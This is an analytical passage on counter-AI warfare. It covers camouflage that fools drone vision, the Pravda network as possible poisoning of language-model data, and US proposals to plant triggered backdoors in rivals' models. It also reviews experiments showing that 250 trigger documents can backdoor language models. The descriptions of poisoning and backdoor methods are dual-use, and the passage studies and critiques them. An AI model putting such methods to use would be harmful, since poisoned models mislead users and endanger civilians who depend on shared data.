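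The stripes make a truck easier for a person to see, so they are better evidence of an intent to fool machines than an inflatable tank would be. British ships wore similar "dazzle" paint in the First World War to stop submarine officers judging their course and speed, but a truck's course is obvious from the road. The painters must have expected a machine to look first. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks out of distribution, meaning unlike the images a vision model was trained on. His laboratory's news page, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026), uses "brittleness" to describe how such models depend on very specific features. In Ukraine those features might include forest green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles.

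The paint could matter most during the search phase of a Hornet attack. If the software does not flag the truck, an operator watching several video feeds may never look at it. Once the operator does look, the stripes no longer protect the truck and may even help identify it as military, since no civilian lorry has them. Newdick also assumes that the paint is meant to prevent detection during the search, and points out that Ukraine could train its drones to look for the pattern.

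Ukraine cannot simply make its software less strict, because a detector that accepted any truck-shaped object would also flag civilian lorries on the same road. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend its detections to school buses. The paint therefore exploits a strictness that the drone's designers have good reason to keep.

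The effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether thermal cameras are used alongside ordinary ones, and whether the paint reduces heat, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from the British defence think tank RUSI. Ordinary paint would do little against a thermal camera that works at longer wavelengths, because a warm engine still shows.

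Nobody has published figures that would show whether the paint works, such as how often Ukrainian software detects striped and plain trucks on the same roads. Ukraine presumably has the video to work this out and good reasons not to release it. Brave1's spokesman said only that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that the Ukrainians keep adapting. Russian units can count the trucks they lose but cannot easily learn why a drone ignored one. Newdick calls the paint an improvised response, and the two early patterns are consistent with units experimenting on their own. No public order or manual connects the paint to any theory.

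### The Pravda network

Maskirovka has also spread beyond the battlefield. Maier observes that American doctrine limits military deception to enemy forces, whereas Russian practice has no rule against misleading civilians. The Pravda network may extend that practice to language models.

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed a network of nearly 200 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in many languages. Many have "pravda" ("truth") in their addresses. Few people visit the sites, yet the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. In early 2025 the group suggested that the sites might be aimed at the programs that gather text for language models, and called this "LLM grooming". If so, the network is a crude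 attempt at data poisoning.

The evidence of intent is indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American who runs pro-Kremlin websites from Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but he is not known to control the Pravda sites. Borisov mentions agents who alter information in the large databases that content generators rely on, but only in one sentence and without an example. Chatham House quotes a senior adviser to the Russian military on filling the information space with artificial data, but the adviser was talking about using AI to produce propaganda. Flooding the web could also serve an older purpose, such as raising the Pravda sites' ranking in search results.

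Studies of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots disagree. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of them cited Pravda articles directly. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned four popular chatbots and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They attributed this mostly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds few pages other than the network's.

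The difference in method explains much of the gap. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its questions were leading or came from a tester posing as a propagandist, so its result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. The links also suggest that chatbots found many of the articles while answering. This retrieval failure, which an operator can reduce by blocking the sites, does not show that the articles altered any model's weights. On present evidence, the effect on ordinary questions is small.

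Data voids are a more serious problem for a military analyst. Software that searches open sources for a small village, a newly formed brigade or a weapon first seen last week will often find little reliable information. An enemy could also create a void by inventing a unit and publishing a few dozen pages about it, since no honest source would have mentioned it. This would take far less effort than publishing 3.6 million articles a year. There is no public evidence that the Pravda network has tried this, or that its articles have misled a military system.

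## American thinking on attacking an enemy's AI

American officials, officers and lawyers have publicly discussed attacking an enemy's AI since at least 2019. Americans had begun to worry about their own systems slightly earlier. In 2018 RAND, an American research institute, reported that many of the experts it consulted about AI and nuclear war feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable system by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. People working on battlefield threats then began to point out that an enemy's machines would have the same weaknesses.

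### From 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 Mike Kramer told a special operations conference that an enemy's autonomous weapons were an "attack surface", a set of points where an attacker can get in. Kramer headed the technology and strategy branch of the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization, a Pentagon body that dealt with roadside bombs and similar weapons. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* illustrates his point with the Uran-9, a Russian robotic tank. Soldiers can try to confuse the robot's algorithms by hacking, jamming or deception instead of digging in with an anti-tank weapon and waiting for it.

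Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency told the same conference that autonomy was an Achilles' heel for both sides. He expected rivals to gain an early advantage by accepting more risk than the United States in fielding AI, then to struggle because they do not trust junior leaders to make decisions. That distrust would matter because someone has to take over when the software fails. Later proposals in *PLA Daily* to train officers to overrule their software suggest that some Chinese writers share this worry.

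At an American conference in 2019, Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University explained where to attack an AI system using the "AI stack", a diagram his colleague Andrew Moore had drawn as a guide to building one. In the diagram, planning software depends on models of the world, the models depend on machine learning, and machine learning depends on data and computing power. Damage to any layer therefore affects everything above it. Kang and Li's 2025 essay in *PLA Daily* divides an enemy's AI in much the same way.

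Shaneman also advised the United States to keep adjusting its models' weights, because an enemy who sees enough of a model's inputs and outputs can work out what it does. However, retraining gives the enemy another chance to poison the model.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body that reported in 2021, warned that even small manipulations of data or algorithms could have large effects on an AI system. Two law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, later applied this warning to China in *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point. They reasoned that China's mass collection of data gives it an advantage in training AI, so corrupting the data could reduce that advantage without force. They called such attacks "counter-AI cyber operations".

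Major Brian Strom of the Marine Corps wrote about deceiving AI in a May 2021 master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID*. Marines advance by suppressing the enemy, which means firing at him so heavily that he keeps his head down. Machines do not feel fear, so Strom (2021) concluded that Marines would have to learn to deceive them. He compared the strength of adversarial examples and data poisoning by testing them against simple algorithms, using simulated data. He also thought that the Pentagon had probably invested too little in AI, and wanted more spent on deceiving AI.

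Strom's premise is partly wrong. An army that pays millions for a robot will probably program it to take cover, and gunfire can then pin it down. Strom allows for this by noting that any drive for self-preservation has to be programmed. His argument works best for cheap drones, whose owners don't mind losing them.

Sam Tangredi, a retired navy captain at the Naval War College, was mainly concerned with American weaknesses. In *Sun Tzu Versus AI* (2021), he wrote that AI is a set of statistical techniques and gives worthless answers if its data are false. He invited readers to log in to a shopping website and click on tennis rackets. The seller's software would soon treat them as tennis players, even if they had never played. Companies can tolerate such mistakes because few customers lie on purpose, but an enemy in war will lie whenever it helps. Tangredi concluded that the Pentagon was taking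 a great risk by building military AI on commercial products.

He thought recent experience had made the problem easy to overlook. Iraq, Serbia, the Taliban and Libya could not deceive the American sensor network on a large scale, so commanders grew used to data that were mostly true. China and Russia could deceive it far more effectively. He therefore wanted the Pentagon to spend at least as much on sensors as on AI, and to ask before buying any system whether reliable data will exist in a contested area, whether the system still gives reasonable help when only some of the data are right, and whether it can recognise false data.

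His description of commercial AI is too sweeping. People try to deceive spam filters and fraud-detection software every day, and the developers design for it. More sensors help only if the enemy cannot fool them all at once, which is why the Chinese essay recommends matching a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals. But the three tests are sensible, and an attacker could apply them to an opponent's software. A system that fails the second or third is a good target for decoys.

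### The 2025 call for AI countermeasures

In March 2025 Chuck de Caro, who had done research for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called in C4ISRNET for a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China. He proposed exploiting Chinese leaders' biases, polluting the data behind language models, finding flaws that come from the way an organisation works, and destroying computer hardware.

De Caro compares polluted data to "Window", the strips of aluminium foil that British bombers dropped in the Second World War to overload German radar with thousands of false echoes. He wants the United States to flood the internet with ambiguous text so that any model trained on web pages absorbs it. The comparison is inexact because developers, unlike German radar operators, can keep out signals that look like junk. It is closer for software that searches foreign websites for intelligence, because its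 users cannot risk ignoring much.

He also suggests giving weapons names that have other, much more common meanings, so that searches return irrelevant results. But in his own examples, the odd names lead searchers to the weapon. He reports that a search for "Flying Prostitute" finds the B-26 bomber, and that a search for "Tonopah" with "Goatsucker" finds the F-117 stealth aircraft. A language model would probably be harder to confuse than a search engine, because it uses the surrounding words to work out what a name refers to.

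The second approach relies on Conway's Law, the 1960s observation that organisations design systems whose structure mirrors how they communicate internally. De Caro adds that a dogmatic team will leave larger flaws, and wants experts on the PLA's culture to imitate its habits to predict where its software will fail. His evidence is Google's Gemini image generator, which drew Black Nazi soldiers and female Asian popes when it launched in 2024. But anyone could find Gemini's mistakes by asking it for pictures, whereas an attacker cannot test a secret Chinese system this way. A general idea of its designers' beliefs would not reveal which inputs break it.

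The hardware proposals require the least guesswork because they would work against any computer and need no theory of AI. Data centres need cooling and electricity, and de Caro writes that their pumps and valves are seldom protected. He recommends high-power microwave weapons against drones, and says these can burn out electronics at about three miles. He hopes for longer ranges from the gyrotron, a Soviet-developed microwave source that nobody has fielded as a weapon.

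De Caro also argues that the developers of a technology become targets when it threatens a country's existence, citing the 1943 British raid on Germany's rocket scientists at Peenemünde and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. He does not discuss the law, or how a government would decide that a programmer's work had become such a threat. The article gives his own opinion, and nothing in it suggests that the Pentagon took up the proposals.

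### Official guidance

De Caro called for a doctrine of AI countermeasures, so he probably knew of none. Others also write as if none existed. Strom observed that the 2018 National Defense Strategy recognised the importance of AI but did not address combat between two forces that both use it. In June 2025 an army lawyer, Major Aaron Conti, urged the Pentagon to add "covert operational doctrine" to its technical defences. None of the three claims to have searched every manual, and a passage on deceiving automated sensors could easily go unnoticed in a publication on electronic warfare. Their evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that no prominent public doctrine on the subject existed by mid-2025.

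Existing guidance covers much of what is involved in attacking an enemy's AI, but under other names. The Joint Chiefs' deception manual deals with deceiving people, so it covers tricks on recognition software that also mislead a commander. Electronic warfare and cyber units are already responsible for jamming drones' data links and hacking servers, whether or not the targeted system runs a trained model.

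Senior commanders have gone further, with a broader aim. According to the Atlantic Council's *Information fires*, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, and Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, have made it a priority to counter the enemy's command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting (C5ISRT). Paparo did so in testimony to Congress in 2025 and Caudle in the US Navy Fighting Instructions of 2026. Software that finds and ranks targets is part of such a network, so an order to disrupt the network would cover it. Like the Chinese idea of systems confrontation, this aim gives no reason to attack the AI model in particular.

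The Atlantic Council paper argues that current doctrine, organisation and purchasing are too slow for the effort against enemy networks, and that the United States needs to have the means ready before a war begins. It does not assess AI separately.

A doctrine specific to counter-AI warfare would mostly help with decisions that older manuals leave open. Suppose an electronic warfare unit tests a captured drone and finds that a certain painted pattern makes it ignore trucks. Painting every truck would save lives immediately, but the enemy would notice within days and retrain the software. Saving the pattern for a major offensive would bring a larger benefit but leave drivers exposed until then. Someone needs the authority to choose, and someone has to collect evidence that the pattern still works.

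### The argument for poisoning data in peacetime

Conti's proposal is far more ambitious than camouflage. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues that the United States should secretly corrupt rivals' training data before any war begins. The Lieber Institute published the piece on a blog with a notice that authors do not speak for the institute or for West Point, so it is a serving officer's opinion without official weight.

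One American argument for poisoning an enemy's training data starts from the claim that China and Russia increasingly depend on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. If a rival's drones learn from corrupted images, they may fail to recognise American vehicles when fighting starts. Poisoning has to happen before the developers finish training, which may be years before a war, unless the model continues to learn afterwards.

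Conti argues that such early action is normal by citing "preparation of the environment", a concept from the joint manual on special operations, JP 3-05. In his summary, it includes gaining secret access, maintaining surveillance and creating good conditions for later operations. He calls data poisoning a modern extension of this concept.

Counting the poisoning of a model as preparation extends the concept a long way. Mapping a port or recruiting an informant provides information about the enemy without changing his equipment, but poisoning a model sabotages a weapon in peacetime. Preparation also normally serves an operation that commanders have in mind, whereas a poisoned model might end up in a drone, an export product or a border surveillance system that no American planner had considered.

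Conti finds legal authority in Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve such action in a formal finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti envisages another intelligence agency leading, with the Pentagon supplying technical support and AI expertise. He compares this with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, in which several agencies and the military worked together under Title 50.

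He also cites the Defense Department's manual on intelligence activities, DoDM 5240.01. Although he concedes that it does not define particular cyber techniques, he argues that it allows intelligence units to access and exploit foreign military technology with proper authority. Permission to examine a rival's technology does not clearly include permission to damage it. But the manual hardly matters if the president signs a finding, so the legal argument depends almost entirely on the finding.

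The bin Laden raid is a good precedent for cooperation between agencies but a poor one for supervision. The raid was over in a night and the president knew the result at once, but a backdoor might outlast the administration that approved it. Later officials would have to remember that it exists, judge whether it still works and decide whether to use it in a crisis not foreseen in the original finding.

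Corn and Jensen examine whether corrupting Chinese data would break international law, and stress that they are not recommending it. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except with consent, with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence. They find it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI counts as an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They think data poisoning would rarely amount to force, so the United States would not usually need that justification.

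A second rule forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. An operation breaks it if it is coercive and concerns matters that each state may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen write that the intended outcome matters more than the corruption itself. On their reasoning, poisoning would be easier to defend if it only made one model less accurate, but it might be unlawful if the United States used it to dictate Chinese policy or deprive China of a protected right. They add that there is little state practice on the question. Their conclusion that a carefully designed operation could be lawful is reasonable, but a government that discovered such an operation would probably apply the rule more strictly.

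### Effects that wait for a trigger

Conti recognizes that a corrupted model could hurt civilians. The law of armed conflict does not apply in the same way outside a war, but he recommends following its principles as a matter of policy. Distinction would mean poisoning only military systems. Proportionality would mean designing a trigger that makes the model misbehave only in clearly defined military situations, and necessity would mean expecting a real military advantage.

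This argument depends mostly on the trigger. If the trigger is a marking that American vehicles display only in war, the operation in theory has no effect in peacetime and a very precise effect in combat.

In practice, ordinary objects may sometimes activate a backdoor by accident. Suppose a poisoned model runs on 1,000 cameras, each examining 500 vehicles a day, and an ordinary object activates the backdoor once in every million views. The cameras make 500,000 views a day, so this would happen about once every two days. Most of these mistakes would pass unnoticed, but some might not, and an engineer who collected enough of them could work out the pattern. The attacker could not observe any of this or adjust the trigger without going back into the system.

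Conti recommends two ways to avoid detection: stealthy backdoors and gradual poisoning, which adds small distortions over time. Gradual poisoning has no trigger, so it makes the model slightly worse in every situation, including encounters with civilians. An operator who chose it for secrecy would therefore lose the legal safeguard that Conti relies on for proportionality.

His goals for the operation also conflict. He wants backdoors that remain hidden for years, but he also expects poisoning to erode the enemy's confidence in AI and push it back to slower human decisions. The enemy has to discover or suspect the corruption before it loses confidence, and it will then start looking for backdoors. A secret backdoor also cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

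Poisoning a rival's AI would be difficult. Conti thinks the surest method would be to use an engineer inside the rival's programme, though this is also the hardest and riskiest. He lists laboratories, contractors, universities and data stores as other ways in. Citing Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, he writes that more than 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay there, which he sees as an opportunity for recruitment. But graduates who stay in America do not work in Chinese military laboratories, so few of them could probably provide the access he needs.

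Conti acknowledges that rivals are developing checks on their data and can poison American models in return. He considers the United States particularly exposed because it uses open-source, commercial and foreign data in military and related work. He adds that a rival might keep using a corrupted system, kill civilians with it and blame Washington. He still concludes that protecting American troops justifies the method.

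To support that conclusion, he would need to compare what the United States would gain and lose if states routinely poisoned each other's models, and he does not. The United States could lose more than it gains if it depends more than its rivals on outside data. American restraint might not stop China or Russia from trying, so the loss is hard to estimate. But a government that adopts model poisoning gives up the chance to object when others use it.

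### When the corruption spreads

In *The Data Is the Target*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) warn that an attacker who intends only to fool a targeting system can cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation if the attack corrupts data that others also use. Armed forces have a reason to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, because decision-support systems usually become more useful when they take in more data.

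In one example, an AI system with access to intercepted signals and open-source data led American analysts to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship before somebody stopped them. Nobody had poisoned the system, but an enemy who wanted to provoke a confrontation could try to produce the same result on purpose. The software error nearly caused an international incident, but only because people believed the software.

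How much this objection weakens Conti's proposal depends on how the attacker delivers the data. Altering labels in a closed military collection affects that collection and the models built from it. Planting altered images in a public dataset is much easier, but it gives the attacker less control over who is harmed, because hospitals, car manufacturers and American contractors may download the same files. Altering data that a system reads while in use, such as ship positions or news reports, poses an even greater risk to civilians, who rely on the same data every day.

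Planners can choose the narrow method, as Conti would presumably point out, but it requires a rare kind of access that he calls the most difficult. Planners in a programme under pressure to show results would be tempted by the public route.

### Credibility, trust and attribution

An attack on an AI model is hard to tell from an ordinary failure, which could be dangerous in a crisis. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written by its European arm for the British Foreign Office, examines the problem through five scenarios that illustrate what could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first.

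RAND's researchers found that attacks on AI could weaken the credibility of British defence with both adversaries and allies, and that a perceived weakness could be enough. An ally that doubts Britain's air-defence software may make other arrangements for its safety, even if no one has broken it. An adversary with the same doubt may take a risk it would otherwise avoid. The researchers also found that such attacks could favour the offence, which would make striking first more attractive, especially to a state that expects its own AI to fail later.

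Hypothetical numbers show why attribution is difficult. Suppose a missile-warning program has a 5% chance of failing in any given week through ordinary faults, and a 50% chance if an enemy has poisoned it. If it fails during a crisis, the owner's conclusion about the cause depends on how likely the owner thought poisoning was beforehand.

| Belief in poisoning before the failure | Belief in poisoning after the failure |
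|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |

The failure is the same in both rows, but the owner would probably look for a bug in the first and conclude that it was under attack in the second. Public proposals for peacetime poisoning, especially from serving officers, give rivals a reason to start from the second row. The United States could then be blamed for a malfunction it did not cause.

According to RAND, non-state groups make the problem worse because the techniques are becoming easier to obtain, adding to the list of suspects. RAND also warns that some communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on software in a conventional campaign could therefore reach nuclear command by accident, and the victim might think someone was trying to disable its deterrent.

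Kunertova is less worried than RAND about AI as a separate cause of escalation. She found that states respond to effects on the ground, such as the choice of target, physical damage and casualties, whatever part AI plays. By that standard, a dormant backdoor would not provoke a response, at least until someone found it. She agrees, however, that fast and opaque systems leave more room for misperception, so the two studies differ less than they seem to. RAND examines what states may wrongly believe before anyone is hurt, while Kunertova's conclusion about how states respond applies best once the damage is visible.

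Both studies rely on expert opinion and imagined scenarios, because there is no public record of a crisis that began with a poisoned model. RAND's recommendations still seem worthwhile and inexpensive. They include sharing information about incidents with allies, reviewing serious failures, and agreeing red lines and channels of communication with adversaries. A hotline would help only if each side believed the other's denials, and a secret poisoning programme would give both sides good reason to doubt them.

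### Classified work

If a programme like the one Conti proposes already existed, the public would not know about it, because covert action depends on concealment. The United States has kept sabotage secret before. Corn and Jensen recall the "Farewell Dossier" of the early 1980s, in which Washington reportedly let the Soviet Union obtain doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. They also mention possible American interference with North Korean missiles. If these accounts are true, official statements at the time disclosed neither operation.

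This does not prove that a secret counter-AI programme exists. The Pentagon may have studied these attacks and found better uses for its money. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined ways of hiding objects from military recognition software and judged many of them infeasible to design and deploy. Strom's complaint about low investment supports this possibility, although Strom, as a staff college student, may have known little about classified budgets. Most of the research the Pentagon has publicised is defensive, and an agency can learn how attacks work from such research without building any.

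Silence is likely in either case, so it is weak evidence. Other evidence would be more useful, such as a contract to test captured recognition software, a court case involving a planted engineer, or a rival's published analysis of a backdoor in one of its own models. Each of these could also mislead. For example, a government that finds a fault in its software may prefer to blame American saboteurs.

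## How well such attacks work outside the laboratory

Most public evidence about attacks on AI comes from researchers attacking their own models, with no enemy trying to stop them. In war, an attacker has to know something about the target, get something in front of its sensors or into its data, and find some sign that the attack is working.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What he must reach | What he can observe afterwards |
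|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar paint or movement | Roughly what the training data contained | The scene in front of the sensor | Whether his vehicles survive |
| Calculated adversarial example | The model's weights, or enough to build a substitute | The scene, at a distance and angle he does not choose | Whether his vehicles survive |
| Poisoned training data | Where the developers get their data | The data, before training ends | Usually nothing until war begins |
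| Decoys | Which signs the enemy's sensors look for | The scene | Whether the enemy fires at them |
| Text planted for a decision-support system | Which sources the system reads | Those sources | Enemy moves, which may have other causes |
| Jamming or bombing | Where the links and computers are | The link or the building | Some of the damage |

### RAND's test of hiding from software

Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team that judged many of these attacks infeasible in 2022, based their study on a hypothetical search. An American force, Blue, looks for a valuable enemy asset using aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software analyses each stream, another program combines the results, and people check whatever it reports. The enemy, Red, wants the software to miss the asset. The study assumes Red can change only physical objects and its own transmissions, because a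 hacker inside Blue's network could do far more damage than altering a few pixels.

The researchers first tested how much Red needs to know. They trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten everyday categories, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving Red different amounts of information.

| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
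|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so Red made the model nearly useless even without inside knowledge of it. Secrecy gave the model little protection in this test, but Red drew its substitute training pictures from the same public collection, which would be much harder to do with a secret military one. Red also changed every pixel, which nobody can do to a real scene.

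For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep through foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. Red again had complete knowledge of the three detection models. When the researchers added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches disrupted detection only at low altitude, where the software might identify the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The test was rough because the models had not been trained on Jeeps, and one often misidentified the Jeep as a building even without the patches.

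Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding from distant aircraft would take patches the size of football fields. This probably overstates the difficulty, because the number of pixels the vehicle fills matters more than the altitude, and a long lens at 25,000 feet can show a Jeep as large as a cheap camera does at 100 feet. A better reason to doubt that patches would work is that Blue can shrink the image before analysing it, which blurs the patch. Red would need a pattern that works at every scale Blue might use.

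The study also calculates that a patch that succeeds 99% of the time would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames a second. The researchers note that this assumes the result in each frame is independent of the others. But successive frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. If each success or failure lasted ten seconds, the Jeep would be detected about once every 17 minutes, but for long enough to track it.

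For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a very bright echo. Placing them on the vehicles cut the model's score for finding and naming targets from 57 to 32 out of 100, but scattering them at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, its score returned to 56. A bright spot also attracts attention, so Blue might send a camera to look.

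The most surprising result came from the audio tests, where ordinary static and a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the sound data, reduced accuracy more than calculated noise that people can barely hear. A speaker-recognition model identified 82% of Mandarin speakers from clean recordings, 70% with the calculated noise, 56% with static and 32% with the lower sampling rate. Listeners would not notice a 10% cut in the sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculated noise was designed for use against transcription software, but it also stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer method had worked over the air in 70 to 100% of its trials, in quiet rooms with the speaker beside the microphone.

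The study is good evidence that calculated patterns hide vehicles poorly. But it does not show that recognition software is hard to fool, since the crudest audio attack worked best. That attack, which lowered the sampling rate to defeat a speaker-recognition model, also counts as counter-AI.

Red's task gets harder when Blue combines sensors, because a printed patch does nothing to a radar. But combined systems can also fail badly. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her, but its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software never predicted that she would cross the car's path. An attacker might therefore defeat badly designed tracking software without hiding, by making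 it keep reclassifying what it detects.

Some of these findings may be out of date. The study was about surveillance from a distance, but the drones that now hunt lorries in Ukraine fly low enough for a vehicle to fill much of the picture, which should make painted patterns more effective. Unlike the patches RAND tested, the white stripes on Russian lorries cover the whole vehicle and required no calculation to design.

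### Marines and a robot

The best-known story about fooling military software also involves no calculation. Paul Scharre tells it in *Four Battlegrounds*, citing an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, using a group of Marines who walked around it. They then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

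The Marines had watched the training, so they knew that the robot had only seen people walking. A wartime enemy would have to guess this. The Marines could also choose how to approach, and they knew at once that they had succeeded. In war, a soldier hiding in a box might be spotted by human sentries, or by an algorithm whose owners had since added boxes to its training data. A single anecdote told by an official cannot establish how often such tricks work, but it does show that they can take little skill when a model has learned from a narrow set of examples.

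### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning has had a much larger test, though on language models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A model that learned to connect the phrase with gibberish would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

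One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on every size of model in the experiment. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more documents to attack. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier experiment had used a share of 0.1%, which for that model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. With the right software, an attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, but 155,000 would take a sustained effort.

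Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an open model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and when they trained an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the German test, the backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

Anthropic calls the gibberish behaviour low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any document into the training data, not the number of documents, because someone sure of getting one page in could make that page longer. The experimenters skipped this problem by adding the documents themselves.

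That matters even more for military models. A program that recognises vehicles learns from images in a closed collection, and the experiment tested neither images nor closed collections. Even if 250 poisoned images were enough, that would not help an enemy who cannot add one to the collection. He has a better chance with a decision-support system built on a commercial language model, because its developers collected much of their text from the public web. The backdoor would still have to survive later training by both the company and the army.

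The attacker would also have to get his trigger to the model during the war. This might be easy with software that summarises intercepted messages, since he could broadcast the phrase and wait for the enemy to record it. But an officer who received gibberish would see that the software had failed and turn to something else, so at best this backdoor would disable the system for a while at a time the attacker chose. A backdoor that made the software leave one brigade out of its summaries without any sign of failure would be far more useful, but the experiment does not show how many documents that would take.

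### When decoys pay

Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, though decoys require less of the attacker than almost any other method. The arithmetic below illustrates how much decoys can achieve. It uses invented figures because armies do not publish how often their software mistakes a decoy for a real target.

Suppose an army has 100 real guns and 300 decoys. The enemy's model classifies 90% of the real guns and 60% of the decoys as targets, which gives 270 targets, 90 of them real. If the enemy fires one shot at each of 90 randomly chosen targets and always hits, it destroys about 30 real guns. Without the decoys, it would have destroyed 90.

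In general, if there are $R$ real guns and $D$ decoys, and the model accepts a share $r$ of the guns and $d$ of the decoys, the share of shots that hit real guns is

$$\frac{rR}{rR + dD}.$$

The table keeps the 100 guns, the 90% and the 90 shots, and changes the rest.

| Decoys | Share of decoys accepted | Targets reported | Real guns hit | Guns saved per 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90 | 90 | – |
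| 300 | 60% | 270 | 30 | 20 |
| 300 | 30% | 180 | 45 | 15 |
| 300 | 10% | 120 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 93 | 87.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 60% | 150 | 54 | 36 |
| 900 | 60% | 630 | 12.9 | 8.6 |

Whether decoys are worth buying depends on their price. If a decoy costs a twentieth of a gun, 100 decoys cost as much as five guns, and they are worth buying in every row except the one where the model accepts only 1%. But returns diminish. Going from 300 decoys to 900 saves only 17 more guns, but the extra 600 decoys cost as much as 30 guns, so they are not worth buying at that price.

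The enemy's supply of ammunition also matters. With 270 shots, it can fire at every target and destroy all 90 real guns that its model found. The decoys then save no guns, but they absorb 180 shots. If each shot is a $6,000 drone, the decoys cost less in total than the drones they absorb, as long as each decoy costs less than $3,600. If the enemy fires artillery shells instead, the decoys would have to be much cheaper.

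The enemy could also make its model stricter. Suppose the stricter setting accepts only 5% of the decoys but also only half of the real guns. The model then identifies 65 targets, 50 of them real, and the enemy can hit them all. It hits 50 guns instead of 30, but the decoys have still saved 40, because they forced the enemy to use a setting that misses half of the real guns.

Retraining is a better answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, decoys give the defender the examples he needs to train his model to tell them from real guns. If retraining cuts the rate at which the model accepts decoys from 60% to 10%, the number of real guns hit rises from 30 to 67.5. Zhang and colleagues think developers could distribute the update within hours, though nobody can predict how long it will take to notice the problem.

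The calculation leaves out some benefits of decoys. They make more work for the people who check the software's reports, and they can draw fire that exposes the enemy's guns, as Red's did at Zhurihe. The calculation also assumes that nobody checks the 270 targets. A person who did, and rejected most of the dummies, would undo much of the effect.

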